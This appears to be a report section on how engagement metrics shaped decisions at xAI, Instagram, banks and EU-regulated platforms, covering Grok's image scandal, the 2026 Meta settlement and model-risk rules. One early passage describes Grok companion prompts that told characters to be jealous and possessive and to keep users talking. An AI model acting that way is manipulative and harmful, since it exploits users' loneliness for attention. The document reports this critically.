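Counting seconds of use gives a quick, correct answer a low score. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each get what they need from Grok in a minute, for a total of 60,000 seconds. Twenty lonely people who each talk to it for an hour produce 72,000. Bing's query count had the same fault, and Google Search employees had raised a similar objection to YouTube's use of watch time.

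The instructions for Grok's "companions", animated characters that users can talk to, were well suited to raising this number. The instructions, which the reporters obtained from the website's source code, told one character to be extremely jealous and possessive of the user, and another to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled. The system prompt directed the model to hold people's attention, regardless of what its training had rewarded.

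Siddiqui and colleagues also describe looser safeguards. xAI had told staff who labeled Grok's outputs to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so a larger team might still have overlooked the images.

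In December 2025, xAI built its image editing tools into X, and three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. Users began making sexualized pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

The Post's account draws on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and internal documents. The former employees may have grievances, and only two people described the metric. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI fixed any bug immediately. Knobloch's *Media report* repeated the findings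 for the German site heise but added little independent evidence.

The account is convincing about the metric and the warnings because several kinds of source agree. It is less convincing about whether the metric led xAI to loosen its rules. No source describes user active seconds as a reward signal or as the basis for launch decisions, and xAI could have loosened its rules to attract subscribers or because Musk disliked restrictions. The phrase "keep it engaging" doesn't prove the metric's influence either, since, according to xAI, that line was already obsolete in July.

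### Lawsuits and new rules

In January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying users. X announced that it would block sexualized edits of real people where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the app. xAI also advertised new safety jobs. Average daily downloads of Grok rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December.

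Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complained that xAI deflected responsibility and still allowed some sexualized content for subscribers, BusinessWorld reported. Attorneys general from 35 states and territories wrote to the company. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the DC Attorney General's office, includes a demand for a control that would let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content.

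Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). xAI replied that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. The company now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and uses the name SpaceXSI. On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). The state alleges that employees, testers and users gave repeated warnings, but its announcement did not say when (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). These are allegations, though the cases may eventually make public emails like those that exposed Google's argument over queries.

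xAI's written rules are vague about who decides. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) assigned each risk to an unnamed "risk owner" and listed system prompts among its safeguards. It also described public scrutiny on X as a way to find problems. In a December version, xAI (2025) made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits. In the version that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but does not say who judges that. This version focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. xAI may assess other risks, but the main list omits hateful posts and sexualized images, which caused the company's worst public failures.

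### One person in charge

Speed is the best argument for giving one person the final decision, but xAI's quick fixes are weak evidence for it. xAI disabled or reversed each bad prompt within about a day, while Facebook took 14 months to stop rewarding angry-face reactions. xAI was fast mostly because deleting a sentence from a prompt is quick at any company, and nothing in its accounts shows that Musk ordered the reversals in February or May.

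The company was slow to act on the image tool, which needed a bigger decision. Users had complained by June 2025, in a post that received more than 27 million views, but the first restrictions came in January 2026, after a worldwide scandal. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok's users had targeted, told the Post that Musk could stop the abuse single-handedly and that he messaged engineers about changing Grok. Her account should be treated with some caution because she is in a custody dispute with him. If she is right, Musk was the person able to act fastest, and he was also promoting time spent with Grok as a sign of success. In January, he boasted about its rank in the App Store.

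Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on the later stages of Grok's training, sued in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was to present safety findings to its leaders. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, reports that Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who has since left, and that xAI and SpaceX had not publicly responded. If Kim is right, a subordinate kept bad news from the chief executive. A chief executive can correct a problem quickly only if he hears about it, and staff who expect to be fired for reporting it are less likely to tell him.

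An independent reviewer would have to be able to refuse a change Musk wanted without losing their job. The review xAI promised in May 2025 was meant to stop employees from acting alone. It might have prevented the February and May edits, but it offered little protection against the July rewrite or a metric Musk chose himself.

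## Instagram: a rejected safety default and the 2026 court judgment

In August 2026, George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team, told a federal jury in Oakland, California, why he had quit in early 2023. His team had wanted a reminder to take a break from the app to be on by default for younger teenagers. Leaders at Meta, Instagram's owner, refused because they expected people to use the app less. The reminder was separate from Instagram's recommender, but leaders judged it by the kind of usage figures that Facebook had used to settle arguments over ranking.

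Twenty-nine states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of misleading the public about the risks. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18. The parties settled eight days later, so the jury never decided which witnesses to believe.

### A reminder that few teenagers used

Instagram introduced the reminder, called Take a Break, in 2021. It suggested a ten-minute pause after a set period of scrolling, but only to people who had turned it on. One of Volichenko's first tasks in 2022 was to measure how many teenagers used it. He testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's tools for curbing excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). His team found that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenagers had turned on the reminder and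 then taken the break. A later review put the figure at 0.2 percent.

Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document shown in court gave a figure about ten times as high, 1.8 percent. The two figures may measure different things. If 1.8 percent of teenagers turned the reminder on and 0.165 percent took a break, only about one in eleven of those who turned it on took one. The figures may also come from different dates, and Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, was unsure that 1.8 percent was accurate. On either figure, the reminder had no effect on at least 98 percent of teenagers.

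Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave the public a much more flattering number in a company blog post about new safety features. He published it on December 7, 2021, the day before he testified to Congress. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* quotes the post's claim that once teenagers set the reminders, "more than 90 per cent of them keep them on". At a take-up rate of 1.8 percent, 180 out of 10,000 teenagers would turn on the reminder and at least 162 would keep it on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the take-up rate, so a parent reading the post could not have known how few teenagers used the reminder.

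The 90 percent figure was a poor measure of the feature's success, though it may well have been true. People who look for a break reminder are the most likely to want one, so the figure could stay high even if few people looked.

### Why leaders refused

Volichenko's team argued that the reminder should be on by default for teenagers, because many more people use a feature when they don't have to find it first. The team thought it unrealistic to ask for this for every teenager, so it narrowed the proposal to 13-year-olds new to Instagram. MLex (2026) reports that leaders refused even that. Volichenko told the jury that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products.

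SBS reports that the refused default was for a different tool, Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. The team may have asked for both, since MLex describes the proposal as covering "features such as" Take a Break.

A break reminder is meant to reduce time spent on the app, so judging it by time spent counts its success as a failure. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 teenagers each spend 90 minutes a day on the app, or 90,000 minutes in total. If a reminder persuades 100 of them to spend half an hour less, the total falls by 3.3 percent. If it persuades only two, the total falls by less than 0.1 percent. A company that refuses any change that reduces usage by more than 1 percent will therefore reject the effective reminder and approve the one almost nobody follows. Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare proposal had the same flaw.

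A default for new 13-year-olds would have affected few people at first, but more every year. After five years, it would have included everyone aged 13 to 17 who had joined at 13 and kept the setting. Leaders who looked that far ahead could reasonably have expected a large loss of usage, so the refusal looks less excessive than the small initial effect suggests. They could also have treated the first few months as an experiment, measured the loss, and then decided.

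Volichenko said they were reluctant because they feared having to account for the loss. If the core metrics fell sharply, he said, several levels of leadership would have to "report it up" and explain why they were "kind of tanking these metrics".

This gave managers a reason to refuse even when they doubted the metric. A manager who approved the default and lost usage would have to justify the loss to his superiors. He would not have to justify refusing it, because no core metric falls when a teenager keeps scrolling. Suppose he thought the default would probably help teenagers but had a one-in-three chance of visibly reducing usage. He might reject it to avoid having to defend the loss, even though his superiors would have accepted it if asked. Nobody senior would then have to decide how much usage to give up for teenagers' well-being. A company could reduce this bias by requiring managers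 to report rejected safety proposals as well as falling metrics.

Meta also lacked a metric for one problem that might have needed reporting. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13, according to Fortune (2026). He contrasted this with Meta's sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts. Managers had to explain falls in usage, but nobody had a target for keeping young children off Instagram.

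Instagram had apparently weighed a safer default against growth before. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group's summary of court documents, wrote that the growth team had determined by 2020 that making accounts private by default would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The group calls this the underlying reason for not protecting minors. The estimate is more useful than that interpretation, since a company can predict that a change will lose users and still reject it for other reasons.

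### How far to trust the account

Volichenko is one former employee, and the states called him as a witness. Meta's lawyer began the cross-examination by showing that he had rarely stayed at any company for more than two years, which has little to do with whether leaders refused the proposal. Meta left the reminder off by default until late 2024, so the refusal itself is easy to believe.

Volichenko's evidence about motive is weaker. He testified that his manager had told him not to worry about low adoption because the team existed partly to protect Meta from coming lawsuits. This is one manager's remark, recalled more than three years later, and a company can want both to help teenagers and to have something to show a court. Still, Béjar called Take a Break "designed to fail", and if Meta wanted the feature partly as evidence, it had less need for teenagers to use it.

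Mosseri testified that the reminder had helped less than Instagram hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner. He also said the low take-up became "entirely moot" once Meta made the reminder the default on its new teen accounts in 2024. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that Meta did this only after the states sued. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change. The low take-up still mattered for teenagers who used Instagram in the three years before the change.

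Mosseri grew frustrated that Slothouber kept returning to one feature when Instagram had launched many. He also compared the reminder to posting, noting that only one in 50 people posts a photo or video on Instagram on a given day. The first point is fair, because one failed tool doesn't show that all the others failed. The comparison with posting is bad, because a single post can entertain thousands of people who never post, while a break reminder helps only the person who sees it.

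### What Mosseri saw

Mosseri could have changed the default only if he knew there was a problem, and company lawyers had some control over what he was told. In July 2023 Instagram employees prepared slides about teen safety for him and other leaders. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports the employees' finding that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was 2.5 times bigger among teenagers than among adults. Teenagers also viewed content that Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them at 1.5 times the adult rate. Anyone responsible for the recommender would have wanted to know this, even though some teenagers may have found the content by searching or through friends.

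A company lawyer told the employees to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to messages shown at the trial. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that other messages mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files". The "facebook files" are presumably the Wall Street Journal's 2021 articles based on Haugen's documents.

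Mosseri said this was news to him and that he thought lawyers reviewed such material to make sure it was accurate and made sense. *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (Yu, Schulze and Najib, 2026) reports that he also denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information, and said he had consistently told his teams that he wanted to understand how things worked. Nothing reported from the trial contradicts that. But his explanation of the lawyers' role doesn't fit the messages very well, because a lawyer worried about accuracy would ask for a wrong figure to be corrected, and these messages were about who would see the material.

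Fogu, who still works at Meta, testified that the instruction surprised him because nobody had ever told him to hide data from leadership. But he said he was eventually allowed to give leaders the figures aloud, and that the slides linked to reports containing them. He also called the presentation the "catalyst" for teen accounts. This is the best evidence in Meta's favor, because it means the warning reached leaders and led to a substantial change.

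It also suggests that the lawyers may have cared less about keeping Mosseri ignorant than about avoiding a record of what he knew. Reading figures aloud informs an executive without leaving a slide that proves he saw them. But a spoken figure is easier to forget than a written one, and a busy executive may never open a linked report.

Mosseri had formal authority over Instagram, but whoever decided which figures reached him held some of the real authority. His general instruction to bring him the facts could not help if a lawyer told staff to leave some out and he never learned of it. Fogu, who ranked below Mosseri, also relied on others to know the figures. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked Fogu for the highest adoption rate Take a Break had ever reached, he didn't know. "I do not read data. That's not my job," he said, adding that he trusted his team.

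### The judgment of August 26

The parties settled in the second week of the trial, while Zuckerberg was still expected to testify. Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land. A consent judgment is an agreement between the parties that a court adopts as its order, so the judge can enforce it. Meta has six months to make the product changes.

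The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy nonprofit, adds an option to turn off autoplay and a parent's power to require that option or the non-personalized feed. Taken together, the two summaries show how the judgment divides control between teenagers and their parents:

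| Setting for users under 18 | Starting rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours | Only a parent can lift the limit |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | Only a parent can lift the block |
| Non-personalized feed | Off | A teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay of videos | On | A teenager can turn it off, and a parent can require this |

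Meta must also mute notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and stop offering teenagers filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. California describes a ban on showing teenagers the number of likes or reactions, but EPIC says Meta will hide the counts "by default", in which case someone might be able to turn them back on.

The two-hour limit goes much further than the change Volichenko's team wanted. A teenager could dismiss the reminder in a second but needs a parent to get past the limit. The judgment also relieves managers of the problem he described, because they can now attribute a fall in teenagers' usage to a court order.

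Most people leave default settings alone, so the limits should stay in place for teenagers whose parents never look at the controls. Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed what share of teen accounts had parental controls turned on, so it is hard to predict how many parents will use them. The limits fail when Instagram mistakes a teenager for an adult, so the judgment requires Meta to detect users under 18. It also sets numerical caps on errors in Meta's age checks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*.

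### What the recommender still maximizes

The non-personalized feed is the only one of these terms that replaces the recommender's objective. It shows posts in chronological order instead of choosing them by predicting what will keep the user watching. The judgment makes the time limits the default but provides this feed only if a teenager or a parent asks for it, so families who do nothing get the limits and keep the personalized feed. If the non-personalized feed proved as popular as Take a Break, at 1.8 percent, the recommender would keep its old objective for 9,820 teenagers in 10,000.

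EPIC makes much the same criticism. It calls the new commitments an improvement, but objects that the most important means of reducing compulsive use is still optional, that Meta can keep using behavioral data to hold people's attention, and that many of the terms overlap with what Meta already claimed to offer. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies in effect that settlements involve compromise and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. That is true, but EPIC's point about the objective is valid whether or not the states could have won more.

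The other terms limit when and for how long the recommender can reach a teenager. These limits can still affect what the company gains from its objective. Suppose 20 teenagers use Instagram for three hours a day and 80 use it for 40 minutes, for a total of about 113 hours. A two-hour limit removes 20 of those hours. Instagram then gains nothing by trying to keep the heavy users past two hours, where the states saw some of the worst harm. But it could recover the whole loss by getting each light user to stay for 55 minutes, well within the limit. If the company still judges its teams by total time, they have a reason to seek those extra minutes.

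Meta also promised to maintain, review and improve its measures for keeping harmful content away from teenagers. This could change which posts appear, as YouTube's demotion of borderline videos did, but the system would still maximize engagement among the posts that remain.

EPIC would rather change the default for everyone. Its model law would let a platform shape a feed only with data that reflects preferences a user has expressed, unless an adult chose a feed based on more data. Unlike a time limit, this would affect what the recommender can optimize. But few people state their preferences, so the system would have much less information and might recommend dull or irrelevant posts. A chronological feed is also biased, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

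The time limit uses minutes as a proxy for harm. The psychologist Jean Twenge, an expert for the states, testified that using social media for more than an hour a day increases teenagers' risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm, and that the evidence as a whole showed a clear causal path. Questioned by Meta's lawyer, she acknowledged that she had never published an academic paper with so definite a conclusion, and that her findings concerned social media in general, not Instagram in particular. One of her own charts showed that boys who used no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. Among girls, unhappiness began to rise significantly only at two hours.

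Two hours is therefore a defensible but rough limit. Half an hour of posts about eating disorders may do more harm than three hours of messages from friends. Neither a time limit nor a recommender that maximizes time accounts for this difference.

### An auditor for five years

The judgment provides for an independent auditor to check whether Meta complies. According to California's summary, the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", will report regularly, and may take concerns to the attorneys general. This last right matters most because in 2023 a company lawyer could have figures removed from a presentation before Mosseri saw them. An auditor who finds similar figures can tell the states even if Meta objects.

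How much the auditor learns will depend on what it can access. Volichenko testified that Meta routinely labeled sensitive messages as confidential communications with its lawyers, including "essentially anything that we wouldn't want the public to see". Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong. If the auditor cannot read documents with that label, Meta could withhold some of the most useful ones.

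California's summary does not mention any power for the auditor to order a change, approve a new objective or stop a launch. It also does not specify who chooses the auditor or which executive must respond to the findings. The states can take a violation to the judge, so the auditor's reports could have serious consequences even if Meta does not have to follow them. But the right to report is weaker than the veto an independent reviewer would have needed at xAI.

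An auditor who checks compliance will ask whether the two-hour limit works and whether a teenager can get around it. Meta could pass every such check while its recommender made the app as hard as possible to leave during those two hours. The duty to improve content safety might give the auditor a reason to examine ranking, but the auditor could do that without asking whether watch time or comments are the right things to maximize.

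Some of the terms create new metrics that could also drift from their purpose. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The target is easy to audit, and a frightened teenager should get an answer quickly. But the company could meet it with automated replies that solve nothing, so the auditor would need to read a sample of the responses as well as time them.

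Reports of the judgment mention both five and ten years because its parts last for different periods. Independent auditing of Meta's compliance lasts five years, according to EPIC and Fortune (2026). The payments run for ten, and ComplexDiscovery describes "a decade of obligations". EPIC also reports that independent third parties will conduct yearly audits of the systems that estimate users' ages. Enforcement of any restrictions that outlast the five-year compliance auditing will depend more on complaints, journalists and the states' own investigators.

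### Guaranteed and conditional payments

Under the judgment, Meta may have to pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land. California rounds this to $17 billion, while MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) gives $17.1 billion. EPIC and Fortune give a total of about $18 billion.

EPIC says that Meta must pay roughly 30 percent of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. That leaves about $12 billion guaranteed and about $5 billion conditional. California's expected share fits this split, since its minimum of $1.5 billion is about 71 percent of its maximum of $2.1 billion.

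The restrictions on teenagers are also partly conditional. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the nighttime block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying "we cannot do it alone". Daily Journal reported that Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us".

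Meta has a good argument, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta then loses usage, and the teenager may get no more sleep. Fear of losing usage to rivals could also have contributed to the refusal in 2022 or 2023, when no rival had to turn on a break reminder. But Meta's appeal is also in its own interest. Meta would owe about $5 billion more if its rivals agreed, and it might well think that a fair price for not losing teenagers to them. If it expects them to refuse, it can make the appeal without expecting to owe the extra money.

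Before the settlement, Meta called the claims unsubstantiated and said the states had no proof that anyone living in them was misled. It estimated in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, and later said they could be closer to $200 billion. Even the lower figure is more than eleven times the maximum it agreed to pay. A company facing that risk might settle whether or not it thought it had done anything wrong, so the agreement is weak evidence about who was right.

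### The states that did not join

California's list of participating attorneys general covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, Florida and New Mexico are missing.

New Mexico had won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in a separate trial earlier in August, according to EPIC. That is more than $400 for each of the state's about two million residents. California will receive roughly $40 to $55 over ten years for each of its about 39 million residents. These figures somewhat overstate New Mexico's advantage, because California also obtained its new limits without waiting for a verdict or an appeal.

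New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the multistate deal was weaker than his own state's result. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the payments per resident support him on the financial terms. The judgment does not directly affect the thousands of similar lawsuits that individuals and school districts have brought against social media companies. Those cases could still require Meta's executives to say under oath who refused the default. Volichenko's testimony, as reported, attributed the refusal only to "leadership".

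## Rules for banks and large platforms that require independent reviewers

The independent auditor in Meta's US settlement can report problems to the states but has no stated power to stop a launch. US bank regulators went further from 2011, when they expected banks to have independent staff check their models and to give risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a weaker version. The European Union requires its largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders and pay for outside audits. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces those duties, told TikTok and Meta that their recommenders needed to change.

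### How the 2011 guidance divided the work

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks how to guard against models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter.

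The business unit that uses a model is normally its *owner*. The owner is responsible for the model's performance, makes sure it goes through validation and approval, and reports any changes. *Validators* check whether the model does what the bank intends. They should not be the model's developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Risk-control staff manage the validation and set limits, while internal auditors check that everyone has followed the rules.

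The regulators had good reasons not to leave the checking to a model's owners. People whose results depend on a model are less likely to object to errors that favor them, and they may not push hard for a correction that would hurt their line of business. They may also conclude that a model is safe because its results look good. Facebook's product teams were in much the same position when angry comments raised the company's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric.

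The regulators called the remedy *effective challenge*, meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. It has three conditions:

- *Incentives.* Reviewers should be separate from the developers, and their pay should reflect how good and how critical their reviews are.
- *Competence.* They need the technical skill to find faults, and they need to know the business that uses the model.
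- *Influence.* They need explicit authority, enough standing in the bank and support from senior management, so that someone acts on what they find.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team had the competence to notice that the April 2025 update was off but lacked the influence to stop the release.

The first two conditions can conflict because the people who know a model best are usually its developers. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed developers to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed their work critically and ran further checks. This is a sensible compromise, but a reviewer who depends on the developers for information can still miss what they leave out.

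Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If they found significant faults, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under tight limits, until someone fixed the faults. If nobody could fix them within the model's design, the bank was to reject the model. Risk-control staff were to have "the authority to restrict the use of models" and could allow temporary exceptions to the usual validation, subject to safeguards such as a deadline.

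These powers also covered models already in use, which makes them relevant to proxy drift. A bank was to review each model at least once a year and decide in advance how much error it would accept. If results kept falling outside that range, the bank was to adjust or redevelop the model. It was also to allow only approved people to alter the code and to log every change. xAI lacked an effective control of this kind when someone bypassed its review of Grok's prompts.

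### A lending model that learns the wrong target

A hypothetical bank wants to make three-year personal loans that customers repay. Waiting three years for results would be too slow, so its developers train a model to predict whether an applicant will miss a payment in the first six months. This proxy works until the bank starts offering loans with very low payments for the first six months. Almost anyone can keep up with those, so the model approves people who fall behind later.

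The bank's policy requires staff to investigate if the 18-month default rate exceeds 5 percent for two quarters in a row. The model's forecasts imply a rate of 4 percent, but the actual rate reaches 5.7 percent and then 6.3 percent. Missed payments in the first six months, which the model was trained to predict, are as low as it forecast, so anyone who checked only those would think the model was working well.

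The monitoring team reports the breach to the risk-control staff and to the head of consumer lending, who owns the model. A validator then splits the recent loans by the size of their early payments. Loans with low early payments make up 45 percent of the total, and 9 percent of them default. Of the other loans, 4.1 percent default, close to the forecast. She concludes that the data and code are fine but the target is wrong.

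The owner suggests simply raising every forecast by about 58 percent, which would bring the average from 4 to 6.3 percent. This would correct the average but leave the applicants in the same order, so the model would still prefer the wrong people. The validator wants developers to retrain the model to predict whether a borrower will default within 18 months. The owner objects that retraining will take three months and that the new model will approve fewer loans, so his division will miss its sales target.

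Risk-control staff can act before this argument ends. They stop the model from approving loans with low early payments and ask loan officers to decide those applications. If the bank makes 2,000 loans a month, 900 of them with low early payments, a default rate of 9 percent instead of 4 would add about 45 defaults for each month of delay. The owner appeals to a committee under the chief risk officer, and the committee keeps the restriction and orders the retraining.

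Before the new version goes live, the validator compares it with the old one on 10,000 past loans that developers kept out of training. Of the 5,000 loans the old version rates safest, 260 defaulted within 18 months, compared with 170 of the 5,000 the new version rates safest. The committee approves the new target and sets new limits. Because default figures take 18 months to collect, it also adds an early warning measure, the share of borrowers who miss a payment in months seven to nine.

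The committee records the names of the people responsible for each step, as the 2011 guidance recommended. Facebook could have used a record like that to answer most of Senator Coons's question about who makes such decisions at the company.

Nobody in this example can change the objective alone. The owner can propose a repair, the validator can challenge it and demand escalation, control staff can restrict the live model, and the committee approves the new target. The chief executive might still overrule the committee, since the regulators left ultimate responsibility with the board and senior management. But a supervisor could then ask why the bank had ignored its own validators, whereas no outsider could question OpenAI or Facebook in this way when they overruled their staff.

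### Whether validators really block models

The regulators suggested checking whether validators have influence by looking for cases where a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of the validators' findings. Like Aghion and Tirole's count of overruled subordinates, this measure needs some correction, because strong validators could have few rejections if owners withdraw weak models before validation.

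Banks rarely publish such records, so the public evidence comes mostly from failures. The best-known failure was at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, less than a year after the guidance appeared, the bank's chief investment office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. Later that month, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of calculating that number, which cut the office's measured risk by about half and brought it back under the limit. The office's trades later lost about $6 billion.

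JPMorgan concluded in its own inquiry, published in January 2013, that the reviewers had required too little testing against past results. It also found some evidence that pressure from the office had made them hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook faults. The reviewers had the authority to refuse the new model, but the people who had broken the limit wanted it quickly.

One case cannot show how often validators give in, and this one became famous because its losses were so large. But it suggests that reviewers should be most suspicious when a new metric makes its sponsor look better. In the lending example, the new target made the owner's results look worse, so he had no reason to push for it unless it was right. At JPMorgan, the office that asked for the new measure got out of trouble by using it.

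### The weaker version of 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, with reviewers who have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the regulators dropped or softened most of the specific powers that gave reviewers this standing.

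| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Limits on use are an option, but the text gives nobody in particular the authority to impose them |
| Serious faults | Stop or tightly limit use, and reject the model if the faults are too severe | Consider whether to adjust or rebuild the model |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the particular model requires |
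| A bank that departs from the guidance | Supervisors expected banks to conform | No criticism from supervisors for that alone |

The invented bank could handle its lending model as before. It could also let the head of consumer lending keep using the model during the argument, and supervisors would not criticize it merely for departing from the guidance. They could still act if poor control of models led to an unsafe practice or broke a law.

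The regulators argue that banks differ too much for one set of arrangements to suit them all, and they expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how a bank organizes its risk staff. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since having a separate review group did not prevent a poor review. But that doesn't show that reviewers need less authority, because even a rigorous validator who cannot restrict a model has to persuade someone who may lose money by agreeing.

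The definition of model risk also narrowed, from the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences in 2026. If a lending model lets people borrow more than they can repay, the bank will probably notice because it loses money. A model that overcharges people who do repay could harm them for years while increasing the bank's profits. Other laws may forbid that, but this guidance gives validators less reason to look for it.

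Generative AI is outside the scope because, according to the regulators, generative and agentic models are new and changing rapidly. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls based on its existing risk management. Simpler AI models, such as the one in the lending example, are still covered, but a chatbot that a bank trained to maximize customers' thumbs-up ratings would not be, even though OpenAI's experience has shown how such training can go wrong. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future".

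### The duties of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles concern independent review or the risks of recommender systems, and a fifth lets the Commission enforce them.

| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The platform | Assess the risks that its service creates, including through the design of its recommender |
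| 35 | The platform | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include adapting the recommender |
| 37 | An outside auditor | Give an opinion on the platform's compliance each year and recommend changes |
| 41 | The head of compliance | Warn the company's management body directly about risks or violations |
| 73 | The European Commission | Find that the platform has broken the law and order it to comply |

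Under Article 34, a platform must assess its risks at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The yearly assessment is especially useful against drift because, unlike Meta's Integrity Review, it covers a recommender even when nobody has proposed to change it.

However, the platform assesses itself, so this article gives nobody else the right to refuse a metric. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found but lets it choose how. The possible measures it lists include testing and adapting the recommender, changing the interface, and changing content moderation. The company can therefore keep its objective if it can show that another measure reduces the risks.

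The auditor under Article 37 is more independent than most reviewers in this report's earlier cases. The platform must pay for the audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The auditor can therefore make the platform justify keeping a metric but cannot make it drop the metric.

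Article 41 comes closest to the bank regulators' idea of effective challenge. A platform must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority, standing and resources. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body. The company cannot remove her without that body's prior approval, so a head of product whose launch she criticizes cannot dismiss her. Her tasks include ensuring that the company reports its risks properly and addresses them effectively. If she thinks a ranking goal is harmful, the article only entitles her to warn the management body, which may still keep the goal.

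Her protection also depends on the body that provides it. Meta's Irish subsidiary provides Facebook and Instagram in Europe, so the directors she reports to may not be the people who choose the objective of a recommender used around the world. Someone in Dublin would have had to pass a warning about MSI on to Zuckerberg.

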